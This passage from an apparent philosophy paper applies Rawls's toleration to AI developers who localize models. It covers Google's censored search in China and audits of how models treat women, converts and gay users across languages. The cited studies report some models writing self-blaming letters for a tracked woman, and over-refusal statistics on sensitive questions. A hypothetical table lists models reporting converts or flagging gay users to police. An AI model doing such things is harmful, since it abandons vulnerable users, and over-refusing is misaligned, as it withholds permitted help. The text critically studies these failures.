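In his remarks on subsidies, Rawls comes closest to saying how toleration affects private parties. He writes that a liberal government should not pay other peoples to become more liberal, but that "persons in civil society" may raise private funds for that purpose. He mentions this exception in half a sentence and does not explain it.

Read literally, the exception counts against binding companies. If citizens of a liberal country may deliberately try to change the kingdom by paying for a campaign for a freer press, it would be odd to forbid a company to refuse to help restrict the press. A company that refuses may not be trying to change the kingdom at all.

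Rawls probably made the exception for private donors because he wanted liberal foreign policy to avoid even the appearance of coercion. A government that offers money also controls tariffs, visas and an army, which a group of citizens does not, so its offer can look like an implied threat. But this explanation depends on the donor's power, not on whether the donor is legally private. A company whose models help run the kingdom's hospitals and tax office might be able to coerce people in a way that a reading circle in Oslo raising $10,000 for the kingdom's newspapers can't. It is also unclear whether Rawls would have counted a large corporation among the "persons in civil society", since he seems to have been thinking of individuals and their associations.

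The exception therefore shows that companies are not bound by toleration simply because governments are, though some companies may still be bound by it.

### Leaving a law alone and carrying it out

A liberal neighbor can tolerate the kingdom's law against mockery without searching manuscripts or stopping poets from publishing. A developer that installs a filter for the kingdom helps enforce the law, because its software checks each line a poet types and blocks the ones that break it. Toleration requires a government not to interfere with the law, which can't by itself justify a company in helping to enforce it.

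We may have no right to stop a neighbor from opening his teenage son's letters and still have good reason to refuse if he asks us to steam them open.

Brenkert (2009), in *Google, Human Rights, and Moral Compromise*, explains how a private company can become responsible for a government's censorship. In his view, the right to information is a right not to be blocked from finding what we otherwise could, so it does not oblige any particular company to supply everything. A search engine that lists only evangelical websites does not violate this right, because its users can look elsewhere. But when a government requires every search engine to leave out the same pages, each company contributes to a system that closes off the information altogether.

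Brenkert says a company is guilty of "obedient complicity" when it follows a government's rules in ways that support the government's intentional and significant violation of human rights, even if the same act would have been innocent had the company done it on its own. He compares such companies to businesses that followed the apartheid rules in South Africa.

A defender of the kingdom could reply that a decent people honors human rights, so a company that obeys its laws is not complicit in any violation. This reply depends on Rawls's list of human rights, which leaves out the right Brenkert relies on, freedom of expression under Article 19 of the Universal Declaration. But Rawls kept his list short partly because he was deciding when outsiders may intervene. A right may be too disputed to justify sanctions and still be important enough that we should not help to violate it. The list is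 therefore a poor guide to what a company may help a government do.

A developer begins to participate in this sense when its product helps make people comply. Stating a local rule or using local manners is usually not participation.

### Google's censored search in China

The best-known dispute over such participation concerns Google's search engine in China. By 2000 Google offered a Chinese version from servers outside the country. In 2002 the service became unreliable, and Chinese internet providers began to filter out pages on subjects such as Tibet, the religious movement Falun Gong and Tiananmen Square. The filtering also slowed other searches. Between 2003 and 2005 Google's main Chinese competitor, Baidu, raised its market share from 2.5% to 46%, while Google's fell below 30%.

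In 2006 Google decided to run a separate, censored search engine from servers inside China. The government did not give the company a list of forbidden terms, so it studied what was already being blocked and made its own. It told users when it had removed results. It also kept its email and blog services out of China, so that it would not hold private information there that the government could demand.

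Google argued that it would give Chinese users a faster service and more information than they could otherwise get, and that it had to obey local law. Brenkert replies that the first argument treats all information as equally valuable. More pages about picnics on Tiananmen Square do not make up for missing pages about the 1989 massacre.

The business ethicist Michael Santoro proposed a "fair share" theory, under which a company has a particular human rights duty only if it can influence the government's policy and withstand the losses from resisting. Google could not change Chinese censorship and feared losing an enormous market, so under this theory it seems to have had no duty to refuse to comply. Brenkert rejects the theory because it would excuse companies from responsibility for many kinds of harm whenever they were too weak to change the law. Google's founders also expressed regret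 about the decision to comply, which would make little sense if they had done nothing wrong.

Brenkert concludes that Google did something wrong but may have been permitted to do it. He calls this a moral compromise, in which someone violates one important value to protect others that conflict with it. He proposes four tests for when such a compromise is justified.

| Test | What the company has to consider | How Brenkert applies it to Google |
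|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Whether it gains an unfair advantage over companies that refuse, and whether refusing would demand too much of it | Its competitors were all filtering, and staying out could have seriously damaged the company |
| Harm | How grave the violation is, and whether the company adds to it | Google threatened nobody's life directly, and the government would have blocked the pages anyway |
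| Integrity | Whether it has decided seriously and openly, and has kept its central commitments | Google did not act capriciously and kept its aim of providing information |
| Mitigation | Whether it has tried to reduce the wrong | Google displayed notices and kept out email and blogs, but could also have published the list of filtered terms |

Other writers reject any such compromise. *Internet Companies and the Great Firewall of China*, which judges Google's choices by natural law and universal human rights, concludes that a responsible company must not help authoritarian states censor. A commentary from the Prindle Institute, written when Google was considering a return to China, questions the excuse that the censorship would happen anyway. Google was free to stay away, unlike a local shop that may have to follow the rules to survive.

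The Prindle Institute's point weakens Brenkert's case on fairness and harm. Google would have lost a large market by staying out, but it is less clear that this would have endangered the company. If every search engine may say that its own filtering makes no difference, none is answerable for what they do together, even though Brenkert's account of complicity holds them responsible for it. His tests of integrity and mitigation are more convincing, because a company can meet them without claiming that its actions have no effect.

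Google gave up the compromise in 2010. According to the Belfer Center's *Google and Global Ethics*, it did so partly because censorship had worsened and partly because someone had broken into Gmail to identify dissidents. Many suspected the Chinese government, though nobody had proved it. The danger to users was real, since Yahoo had earlier helped the Chinese police identify a journalist, who was then sentenced to ten years in prison. If Brenkert is right that Google's permission to compromise depended on its circumstances, the company had to keep checking whether those circumstances still held.

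Brenkert defends Google but holds that the Chinese government was wrong to censor. His argument could apply in a decent society or an outlaw state, and it does not show that the local norm is acceptable. A developer who relies on it has to treat its own compliance as a wrong that it should try to reduce and end. This position is very different from the Rawlsian claim that the norm deserves a liberal's respect.

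A language model can also participate in censorship more deeply than a search engine, because it writes a new answer that leaves out the censored material, in its developer's words. When Google removed a page from its results, it left the other pages as their authors had written them.

### Companies with some of the power of a state

The case for applying Rawls's rule to companies begins with the power a few of them have. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that AI companies already govern in an important sense. The leading developers write rules that affect what people around the world can say and learn, although no political community has authorized them. Some technology companies have imitated public institutions, as Meta did when it set up an Oversight Board to review its decisions about users' posts. Abiri thinks such bodies can make private power less arbitrary but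 can't justify a company's holding it.

Suppose that two foreign models answer most of the kingdom's everyday questions about school, marriage and religion. Both treat anyone who follows the monastery's advice as lacking confidence and needing encouragement to think independently. The kingdom's young people hear this gentle disapproval many times a day, though nobody has threatened the kingdom. The disapproval resembles the contempt that Rawls feared would wound a people and stifle its own reforms. The delegates can't summon a developer to explain it, as they could summon a minister to explain a policy.

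The resemblance is limited because people can argue with a model, ignore it or use another one, while a country can't ignore a tariff. Abiri's argument also applies to a developer that follows the local government closely. If the kingdom's ministry secretly chose how the models discussed religion, the public would be no more able to question the rules than if the developer had chosen them. Abiri recommends that authorities set the rules for AI through institutions the public already recognizes, give reasons in locally familiar terms, and let people challenge the results. A consultation hierarchy might serve this purpose, but a private contract between a developer and a ministry would not.

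AI companies' ties to their own governments are a stronger reason to apply Rawls's rule. In *Introducing OpenAI for Countries*, OpenAI (2025) offered foreign governments partnerships "in coordination with the US government" and described the program as a way to spread "democratic AI" and provide an alternative to authoritarian versions. Axios reported in *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* that OpenAI would work closely with the US government, which controls exports, to determine where its technology could go.

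Under such an arrangement, a company's refusal may be a government's decision. If American officials let OpenAI sell to the kingdom only after the kingdom repealed its law against mockery, that would be an economic sanction, even if the letter came from OpenAI. Rawls's rule would then apply to the officials, and OpenAI could not escape it by saying that it is a private company.

OpenAI's announcement is not evidence that it does this, because the program responds to governments that ask to take part. Rawls allows a decent people to request a loan for liberal reforms, and by analogy a developer may supply a liberal model to a government that wants one. OpenAI's work with the UAE also suggests that neither the company nor American officials make liberal reform a condition of access.

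Rawls knew that private companies could shape how states treat one another. He mentions the East India Company and the Hudson's Bay Company, which held trading monopolies from the English Crown, when he discusses why today's democracies once built empires. He also writes that monopolistic and oligarchic interests prompted the United States to overthrow elected governments in Chile, Guatemala and Iran without the public's knowledge. Unlike the East India Company, an AI developer has no army and rules no colony. But it too may enjoy its government's protection abroad and influence that government's policy.

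Rawls treats these cases as failures of the home country's institutions, since in a properly liberal society private wealth would not control foreign policy. He does not propose duties for companies in response, but his approach suggests that liberal governments are responsible for what their companies do to other peoples. Tseung similarly concludes that states hold the duty to assist burdened societies, but may assign part of it to companies through taxes or regulation, for example by asking a drug maker to supply medicines that few others can produce.

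On this view, toleration gives developers a limited duty. They should not let their governments use them to pressure a decent people, and they can meet this duty without building filters. A liberal government may also have to stop developers from applying such pressure on their own initiative.

### Rules written for companies

Some writers on business ethics directly address what companies owe the societies where they operate, and of these Nien-he Hsieh stays closest to Rawls. In *The Obligations of Transnational Corporations* (2004), he argues that companies from rich countries sometimes have a limited duty to assist people in developing countries, although this duty normally falls on governments. He also adds a right to protection against arbitrary interference to Rawls's theory, and from this right he derives duties concerning human rights, labor standards and the environment.

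Tseung explains the first argument with the philosopher Onora O'Neill's distinction between primary and secondary agents of justice. Primary agents can build institutions and give others powers and duties, while secondary agents mainly do what primary agents require. In Hsieh's view, companies may have to act as primary agents when states neglect their duty of assistance. Tseung objects that an agent with this role would need the power to distribute property and resources, which few people would want companies to have. When a state neglects its duty, the first response should be to make it comply.

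In 2009 Hsieh added an argument from harm. Texaco extracted oil in Ecuador between 1964 and 1990 and dumped oil-contaminated water into open pits. A country with good institutions can regulate such a company and compensate the people it injures. Hsieh argues that where these institutions are missing, the company should help create them. Tseung doubts that this can be Rawls's view, because Rawls does not base the duty of assistance on harm that the helper has caused.

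Even if Hsieh's arguments succeed, they do not help a developer who wants to adopt illiberal norms. Hsieh argues that companies in burdened societies, which lack good institutions, should improve local conditions instead of deferring to them. Hsieh later denied that companies have human rights obligations. In reply, *On the division of moral labour for human rights* (2017) argues that they do, though fewer than states have.

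Thomas Donaldson and Thomas Dunfee developed a theory that suits localization better. They imagine that everyone who takes part in the world economy agrees on basic terms for doing business. The parties know that communities differ, so they leave each community a "moral free space" in which to set its own norms. A local norm binds a manager if it meets these conditions:

- Most members of the community follow it.
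- Members have a voice in the community's norms and are able to leave.
- It does not conflict with a "hypernorm", a moral standard so basic that it applies everywhere and overrides local norms.

The kingdom's law closing markets on holy days would probably pass. Most traders comply, the Hindu delegates were heard, and those who dislike the law may emigrate if another country will take them. A developer could reach this conclusion without deciding whether the whole kingdom is decent. It could also reject a particular norm in a society that is decent overall, which Rawls's test does not clearly allow.

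The hypernorms are hard to identify. Donaldson and Dunfee suggest looking for norms on which religions, philosophies and cultures agree, but they do not provide a settled list. Mayer and Cava, in *Social Contract Theory and Gender Discrimination*, found that the theory as it then stood contained no hypernorm against even blatant sex discrimination in countries that tolerate it. Andreas Scherer and Guido Palazzo object more generally that philosophers can't establish such standards by imagining what people would agree to. They think companies have to talk with the people their decisions affect. Donaldson has accepted that he and Dunfee neglected this. But where people can go to prison for criticizing the government, a company learns little from asking them in public whether they accept its norms.

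### The UN Guiding Principles

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) give companies a much more definite list. A company should respect all internationally recognized human rights, including at least those in the Universal Declaration, the two main covenants based on it, and the core labor conventions. These rights include freedom of expression, which is in neither version of Rawls's list, and equality between spouses, which is in Articles 3 to 18 of the Universal Declaration but not in the short list in Rawls's main text. So if a government asks a developer to help enforce a discriminatory marriage law, the developer can't answer critics by pointing to the short list.

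Rawls and the Guiding Principles can both be right. A liberal government may have to accept that a decent people restricts the press, but a company should still avoid restricting the press on that people's behalf.

What a company has to do depends on how it is involved in an abuse.

| The company's involvement | What it should do | Example from the kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm | Stop or prevent it | A developer publishes private confessions that believers typed into its model |
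| It contributes to harm by others | Stop contributing, and use its influence to reduce what remains | A developer's filter sends poets' names to police who mistreat them |
| Its product is linked to the harm through a business partner | Use its influence, try to gain more, and consider leaving if this fails | A ministry that bought an ordinary translation tool uses it to read dissidents' letters |

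Before leaving, a company should consider whether its departure would harm people's rights. If it stays while an abuse continues, it should be able to show how it is addressing the abuse. These rules are less strict than a ban on all cooperation, but they require more than compliance with local law.

Under Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 23*, companies should comply with applicable laws and respect human rights wherever they operate. When the two conflict, they should "seek ways to honour" human rights principles and treat the risk of contributing to gross abuses as seriously as a legal violation. The wording is vague about lesser abuses, where a company might obey the law and still claim that it looked for alternatives.

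BIICL, a London institute for international law, has studied what companies do in such conflicts. Some comply only to a limited extent or keep a global policy with local exemptions. Others refer the decision to senior management, join other companies in negotiating, or challenge the law in court. OpenAI's localization policy is largely a global policy with local exemptions, since it keeps one set of rules but allows omissions that local law requires. If OpenAI also challenged a doubtful law, or joined its competitors in asking for a narrower one, it could more credibly claim to have looked for ways to respect its users' rights.

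Under the Guiding Principles, companies have the same responsibility to respect human rights in every country, so a decent government's request for a filter has no special status. A company that follows the principles has to examine the particular request and the people it would affect.

### A reason for respect, a permission or a duty

Rawls's argument concerns peoples that can coerce one another, and it obliges them to refrain from doing so. It does not give a developer a duty to adopt a decent people's norms. The closest it comes to giving companies a duty is a limited one not to let themselves be used to pressure such a people, and this rests mainly on what their governments owe that people.

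Rawls's toleration of decent peoples gives some support to permitting a developer to fit its product to a society with unequal institutions. Liberals can deal respectfully with a decent people without approving of everything it does, which is a good answer to the objection that such a developer betrays liberal principles. A developer may therefore help the kingdom's schools teach their Buddhist curriculum or leave the holy days free in a trader's schedule. But if a norm requires the developer to restrict or disadvantage people, the developer needs a separate reason to help, such as preventing serious harm. A compromise of the kind Brenkert describes might excuse the developer's participation, but it would not make the norm acceptable.

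Of the reasons for toleration, respect carries over best to companies, because it does not depend on who is dealing with the kingdom. People value taking part in their own political culture, and a powerful company's contempt can hurt them as much as a government's. This reason is stronger when the society really consults its members and when the developer has enough influence to affect how they live.

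If the kingdom's ministry asks a developer for a filter against mocking the monasteries, the developer should, out of respect, find out why the law exists, listen to both the monks and the poets, and explain its answer in terms both can understand. It may still refuse. If it does, it can keep supplying a model that addresses abbots correctly and describes the law accurately, and it should not require the ministry to drop its request in return.

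## Women, religious minorities and what a model assumes by default

A developer that examines whom a local norm affects will soon have to consider women and religious minorities, because a decent society may treat them as less than equal. Rawls limits this inequality, but his limits apply to governments and don't establish what a model should assume about the particular woman or believer using it.

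### What Rawls requires for minorities and women

A decent people may grant liberty of conscience unequally, but it may not persecute any religion. Rawls adds that it may not deny a religion the "civic and social conditions" for practicing in peace. A government that jails no Hindus but does nothing when crowds break up their weddings violates this requirement. In a note, he cites the political theorist Judith Shklar, who described a liberalism centered on fear as one of "permanent minorities". A permanent minority can't count on getting its way through consultation, so it needs protection that doesn't depend on the outcome.

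Emigration is a last resort of this kind. Rawls wants religious minorities' right to leave to be more than "merely formal". If a state lets Hindus leave but makes them surrender their land first, their right is merely formal. He bases the right on unequal religious freedom "if for no other reason", so women and political dissenters could claim it too.

Where women have been oppressed, Rawls wants them to hold most seats on the bodies that represent them, and consultation must stop all violations of their human rights. He seems to expect more in the book's introduction, where he explains why the causes of immigration would disappear in a world of liberal and decent peoples. One cause is population pressure, which he thinks such peoples can resolve once women have "equal political participation with men and assured education".

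Neither of these is among his criteria for decency. If he meant them as conditions, a decent people could keep its official religion but could not bar women from school or from an equal share in politics, and much of the feminist criticism would not apply. He was more likely predicting how such societies would develop. The passage still suggests that he did not expect decent peoples to keep excluding women.

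### Whether a group can speak for the women in it

The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1999) that giving cultural groups special rights often strengthens the men who lead those groups. The customs these leaders most want to protect tend to concern marriage, divorce and inheritance. Including women in negotiations over group rights may not be enough, because older women often gain standing by upholding the customs. Okin therefore wanted younger women in particular to be included.

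She was writing about groups inside liberal states, where a woman can still vote and sue as a citizen. The objection is more serious for a consultation hierarchy, because its members reach the government only through their groups. Martha Nussbaum goes further and, in a passage that Macedo quotes, sees "no obstacles" to justifying the same basic entitlements for everyone in the world. On her view, better representation would not be enough, because a woman's basic entitlements should not depend on who represents her.

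In the hypothetical mountain kingdom, a 24-year-old woman works in a dairy, and her husband's family takes her wages. She wants to keep them, and she wants a divorce. The herders' body consists mostly of heads of households. Most members of the women's body are women, as Rawls suggests, but most of those women are mothers-in-law who benefit from the present arrangement. Neither body raises her complaint, so the ministry sincerely concludes that women in the kingdom are content.

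The best reply on Rawls's behalf begins with the urgent human rights, which include personal property, so the courts must protect a young woman's wages even if no delegate mentions her. Rawls also lets dissenters who are dissatisfied with an official reply protest again and receive a fuller one. Macedo adds that a people deserves full respect only if its institutions give a voice to dissenters, minorities and the most disadvantaged, and if those in power respond to them. To meet this standard, a kingdom would need some way for young women to be heard without going through their mothers-in-law.

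This reply protects the dairy worker's wages but perhaps not her ability to divorce, which the short list doesn't cover. She depends on Macedo's more demanding version of consultation for that. Okin's objection therefore still applies to interests the list leaves out, including many of the family matters that concerned Okin most.

The dairy worker can tell a language model what she wants without going through a delegate. But if the model infers her wishes from her country or language, her group's presumed views again take the place of her own.

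### Audits of gender and sexuality

Researchers can test for such inferences by repeating a request in several languages or by adding a country to it. *Same violence, different answer* (Chang, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026) used a request from a woman whose boyfriend wants to track her phone. She asks for help with a letter that apologizes for resisting and says everything is her fault. The researchers sent versions of this request to seven models in nine languages, without naming a country, and scored 3,528 replies.

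A reply passed only if it declined to write the letter. The models declined in 83% of cases in Hebrew, 79% in English, 64% in Arabic, 54% in Hindi and 43% in Chinese. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined in every language, so the differences came from the other five. DeepSeek's model declined in 84% of English cases but only 2% of Chinese ones, and Qwen's declined in 96% of English cases but only 25% of Chinese ones. The same five models also endorsed the woman's self-blame, or recast the surveillance as devotion, in 49% of their Hindi and Chinese replies, compared with 10% in English. This measure is less certain because human coders did not check it separately.

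In *Do AIs think differently in different languages?*, Piper (2025) found much less variation. She put 15 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a DeepSeek model in six languages, three times each. When a woman wrote that her husband had hit her and asked whether it was her fault, every model's answer was no in every language. When a parent who didn't "believe in" homosexuality asked what to tell a gay son, ChatGPT recommended openness and support in Arabic and Chinese as well as English.

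The two results are compatible. Piper's user asked what to think about a blow, which is plainly violence. Chang's user had already accepted the blame and described the tracking as love, so a model had to recognize the problem without her help. Questions that state the issue openly may miss the cases where language matters most.

*Do frontier LLMs still express different values* describes a test in which GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and two smaller models rated topics from 0 to 100 by how important and positive they are for society. Homosexuality generally scored lower in Arabic than in the other languages, and religion scored higher, while scores for gender equality varied comparatively little. Chinese prompts produced relatively high scores for homosexuality. Ratings are weak evidence of how a model would advise someone, but the Arabic pattern was similar across the models.

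Writing to a model in the local language does not make it more faithful to local opinion. *The Alignment Veto* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2025) compared 26 models with surveys from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Switching from English to Arabic, Persian or Turkish lowered the match by 0.05 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with average local opinion. Models refused questions about LGBTQ+ people most often, in 42% of cases. They answered most questions about gender equality readily, but their answers differed widely from local views.

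Telling a model the user's country seems to affect its answers less than it once did, though the evidence is thin. For *Exploring LGBTQ+ Bias in Generative AI Answers*, Vicsek, Vancsó and colleagues (2024) collected 800 replies to hostile statements about gay people in February 2024. Explicit support for LGBTQ+ people made up 14% of the words in ChatGPT 3.5's replies. It fell to 9% when the user claimed to live in Saudi Arabia and to 8% when the user claimed to be a conservative Muslim. In Google Bard's replies, the level of support stayed the same for the Saudi user but fell from 54% to 28% for the conservative Muslim. Both systems are long obsolete. *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet on 55 survey items and found that naming any of 12 countries changed how it framed an answer but not the position it took.

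Models can also introduce gender roles in tasks that have nothing to do with values. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) found that models can reproduce a country's gender patterns on request, yet favor men when they write media in local languages. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that GPT-5 mini wrote differently for women and men, and that the differences were similar across languages. The size of these differences did not correlate with gender inequality in the countries concerned. A user in an unequal society may therefore encounter a stereotype that did not come from that society.

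### An audit of religious conversion

*When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models treat joining and leaving a religion alike. The study covered all 182 possible conversions between 14 identities, including atheist and agnostic. For each one, a simulated user told a model that they had belonged to one religion all their life, felt drawn to another, and wanted its thoughts. The researchers collected 3,640 replies from 20 models. GPT 5.4 rated each reply from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging), and its ratings agreed closely with those of six human raters.

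Unequal treatment was measured by taking the difference between the average score for joining each religion and the average score for leaving it. The final score was the average size of these differences across all 14 identities, so a model that encouraged or discouraged every change equally would score zero. Every model showed some asymmetry, and Grok 4.20 showed the most. On average, the models favored Catholics, Bahá'ís and Sikhs, and disfavored atheists, agnostics and Jehovah's Witnesses.

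No model openly urged anyone to convert, and Israelsen and colleagues leave open whether the asymmetries amount to bias, since religions differ in how they receive new members. Their audit also didn't vary language or country, so it can't show whether a model would advise a convert differently in Muscat than in Madrid. But it does show that models may respond less warmly to a person leaving religion altogether than to someone joining a church, even without any government request.

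Language can matter for religious minorities too. For *Lost in Translation*, the ADL, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, compared 800 replies from four chatbots in English and Persian and concluded that the chatbots fail Persian speakers. This affects Iran's Jews as well as the majority.

### Training, not localization

None of these audits gives evidence that a developer deliberately adapted its model to a country's norms about women or religion. Chang's team used the models' default settings and did not name a place, so language was the only geographic clue.

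Uneven training is a more likely cause. Anthropic found that Claude expresses warmth most in Arabic and Hindi, and rigor most in English and Russian. *One Model, Many Personalities*, a commentary on that research, quotes the researchers' suggestion that imbalances in the training data could explain the differences. The researchers "aren't yet sure how much of this variation is desirable".

The amount of text in a language does not seem to determine how often models decline to write the letter. Models have far more Chinese than Catalan to learn from, yet the five weaker models in Chang's study declined in 61% of Catalan cases and 20% of Chinese ones. Chang and colleagues suggest that Catalan texts may contain more feminist discussion of control and consent, but they did not examine the texts. The models from DeepSeek, Qwen and the French company Mistral also complied more often in the languages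 of their home regions. Their developers may have done less safety training in those languages than American companies do in English, but the study can't separate this from other causes.

Safety training seems to explain many refusals. Zahraei and colleagues found that OLMo-32B's refusals of sensitive questions rose from 9% to 19% and then 36% over three successive stages of training. The answers it still gave did not become less accurate. Developers add this training deliberately, but not to suit Algeria or Oman. GPT-5 had almost no excess refusals and gave the most accurate answers on sensitive topics, so developers do not have to sacrifice accuracy to reduce refusals.

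Rawls's case for toleration does not cover accidental differences in how a model responds across languages, because no society decided, through consultation or otherwise, that a model should help a woman blame herself when she writes in Hindi.

### Four requests

A developer can also adapt a model deliberately. The table applies the five kinds of adaptation to four people in a peaceful country whose law restricts all of them. Some entries describe things a model should not do.

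| What the model does | Wife who wants to travel | Believer with an inheritance question | Convert | Gay user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the rule | Explains when the law requires her husband's consent | Gives the shares under the believer's school of law | Lists the offenses and penalties | Explains what the law punishes |
| Adopts manners | Uses her formal title | Opens with a religious greeting | Uses the greeting of the faith the convert has left | Avoids sexual slang |
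| Assumes the norm | Drafts a request to her husband | Takes it that all the heirs want religious shares | Treats the conversion as a passing doubt | Asks about his future wife |
| Withholds content | Omits that a court can overrule the husband | Omits other schools' views | Omits how to claim asylum | Declines to discuss homosexuality |
| Argues or enforces | Tells her that good wives ask, or blocks her ticket | Tells a daughter that half a share is fair | Urges repentance, or alerts the police | Urges him to marry, or flags his account |

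The wife asks whether she may visit her sister abroad without her husband's consent. The law requiring his consent is compatible with Rawls's short list of human rights but not with the longer one, Articles 3 to 18 of the Universal Declaration. If she wants to leave the country for good, Rawls's requirement that decent peoples allow emigration also applies, and that right is merely formal if she needs her husband's signature to use it.

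The model should explain the law and any exceptions, including how to ask a court to overrule her husband. It shouldn't assume she wants to persuade him, though it can help if she does. It also has to distinguish law from custom. If parliament repealed the consent rule five years ago and many families still follow it, telling her "you need his permission" would misstate the law and hold her to a rule her government has abandoned.

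A man asks how Islamic law divides his late father's estate between him and his sister. Rawls's short list of human rights doesn't specify how large a daughter's share should be. The model can answer without deciding that, because he asked for a religious ruling. His wording gives the model a reason to answer in religious terms, but his country doesn't, since a Muslim in Chicago could ask the same question.

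Accuracy is the harder problem. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (2025) tested whether models knew the rulings of the four main Sunni schools of law and whether they declined to answer when they should. Gemini, GPT-4o and the Arabic model Fanar did well, though their performance varied by school and language. *IslamicMMLU* (2026) objects that a single model generated the answers that test treated as correct, so the scores may partly measure agreement with that model. It also proposes checking models for bias toward a particular school. A careful model would ask which school the man follows and suggest that he confirm the result with a scholar.

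A religious ruling may cost his sister money, even though she hasn't asked for one. If local law lets the heirs agree on equal shares, the model should tell him so. If the sister asks only "How much will I inherit?", the model should give her the legal position first and not assume that she wants to follow religious law.

A woman raised as a Muslim has become a Christian and asks what could happen to her. Only the longer list expressly protects a change of religion, but Rawls's ban on persecution gives a clearer answer. She can't practice her religion in peace if she could go to prison for converting, even if people raised as Christians may worship freely. A state that punishes her is therefore not decent in Rawls's sense.

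Rawls does not discuss lesser penalties, such as a registry refusing to record a woman's conversion from Islam or a court giving her share of an inheritance to her Muslim brother.

The model should tell her about all these risks so that she can protect herself. It should also explain how to leave and where she might claim asylum, since Rawls requires her society to help her emigrate. Nothing in his argument supports withholding this information or pressing her to return to Islam. If the model reported her, the developer would be taking part in persecution.

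A nineteen-year-old man writes that his family is arranging a marriage for him, that he is gay, and that he has told nobody. His situation fits the title of *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of why LGBTQ+ people use or avoid chatbots for personal advice.

Rawls's list protects him from murder and requires courts to apply the law to him as they would to anyone else. The list doesn't mention sexual orientation, and the short version doesn't clearly forbid prison for consensual sex. The longer version might, because Article 12 protects privacy. Article 16 requires free consent to marriage, which would help him if his family tried to force him to marry, but not if the police arrested him for consensual sex.

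Consultation can't fill this gap. A body that represented gay people would need openly gay members, and gay people can't safely be open while the law punishes them. The government may then report truthfully that no group has complained. If a developer let local institutions decide everything outside Rawls's list, this man would have to depend on institutions he can't approach.

He needs practical help, such as ways to delay the wedding, advice on whom he might safely tell, and a warning that others may read his messages. A model can give him this help and also warn him about the law. Albergotti's hypothetical notice, which tells a user that a request violates local law, would be honest about the censorship, but it could frighten him into silence and would leave a record on his phone.

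### Why a country is poor evidence of a person's values

*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) asked models to predict how adults in a given country and year would answer survey questions, including whether homosexuality is ever justifiable. The models captured differences between countries better than changes over time. A default based on such a prediction can go out of date, and even an accurate one can misjudge an individual user because it describes a population.

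People who ask about a sensitive subject aren't a random sample of the country. Suppose that 200 out of 10,000 adults have privately left the official religion. If 30% of them ask a model about the penalties for conversion, and 0.5% of the other 9,800 ask out of curiosity or for work, then 60 of the 109 people asking have left the religion. That is 55% of those asking, compared with 2% of the population. The question is therefore much better evidence of a user's beliefs than the country is, and a model that assumed the user was a loyal believer would be wrong more often than not.

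A country label can also make a model overconfident. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) describes a robot that must seat a business dinner in Riyadh. The host has asked for mixed tables, but an employee says privately that the venue prefers to separate men and women. When researchers removed the location, GPT-5.6's plan included a structured inquiry and human review. With Saudi Arabia named, its plan was tidier and more decisive. In Llama 3.3's plans, by contrast, the robot could dismiss a complaint only when no country was given. Removing the country therefore isn't always safer, but the host's request should count for more than the name of the city.

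Adding more categories doesn't solve the problem. In an example from *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026), GPT-4.1 played a Buddhist woman from Singapore and was asked whether her government should have the right to collect information about people without their knowledge. It suggested that this might be acceptable for the greater good, but the answer recorded in the World Values Survey was that the government definitely should not have this right.

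A default assumption that most users can easily correct may be almost impossible to correct for those it harms most. If a model wrongly takes a pious woman for a skeptic, she can tell it that she is a believer, which is safe to say where she lives. But a skeptic it takes for a believer can correct it only by typing something that could get her arrested, so she may prefer to accept the wrong answer.

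Guessing that someone holds the majority's view is also disrespectful, in a sense that Rawls's theory helps to explain. A decent people may outvote a minority, but its officials must hear the minority's objection and reply to it. A model that makes this guess about a member of the minority ignores any objection she may have. In a country that isn't decent, it may also treat what she says out of fear as her opinion.

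Ignoring the country also causes problems. Pourdavood found that Claude's values were closest to those of Northern European and English-speaking countries, and on most items lay outside the range of all 90 countries surveyed. A model would insult many wives in Riyadh if it assumed they all wanted to escape their husbands' authority. Piper is glad that chatbots support equal education for daughters in every language, and she is right that a model needn't become sexist to suit sexist users. But a model can support equality without assuming what a particular woman wants.

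Chang and colleagues answer a similar charge of paternalism. They want a model to say that the woman is being controlled, counter her self-blame and affirm her right to decide, including her right to reject the model's view of her relationship. They admit that this standard is broadly Western and that applying it in every language could make the answers too uniform.

A model can often help a user without knowing their values. It can tell the wife what the law requires, how to ask her husband for consent, and how to apply to a court if he refuses. That answer is useful whether or not she accepts his authority, and she doesn't have to reveal her view to get it.

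## Dissent and AI compliance with censorship laws

A model that follows local law can tell a wife how to ask a court to overrule her husband only if people may legally discuss such petitions. Many governments restrict what people may say or read about public affairs, and a developer that complies with these restrictions must make its model withhold the same material. Rawls leaves free expression off his list of urgent human rights, so a decent people may license newspapers and ban some books. But he also requires a decent people to allow dissent, which is impossible without some freedom to speak.

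### The right of dissent and its limits

Rawls describes the right of dissent in several passages of *The Law of Peoples*. Together they give members of a decent hierarchical people the following protections:

- Members may express political dissent at some point in the consultation, often when their group selects its representatives.
- The government must take a group's dissent seriously and reply conscientiously. The reply has to address the merits and explain how the policy fits the common good idea of justice.
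- Officials may not refuse to listen because they think the objectors are incompetent or unable to understand. Rawls calls a government that does this paternalistic.
- Objectors need not accept the reply. They may protest again if they explain why they are still dissatisfied, and officials then owe them a fuller answer.

Rawls connects these rules with the sincerity he requires of officials. Judges who believe the law is just must respect the possibility that someone will show them it is not. He also calls dissent a form of "public protest", which suggests that other members should be able to hear it.

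The right to dissent in a decent hierarchical society is narrower than free speech in a liberal democracy. The government owes its reply to a group, so a herder who complains alone in the market has no claim to an answer. A right to dissent "at some point" could mean a chance to speak at one meeting a year. Dissent must also stay "within the basic framework of the common good idea of justice".

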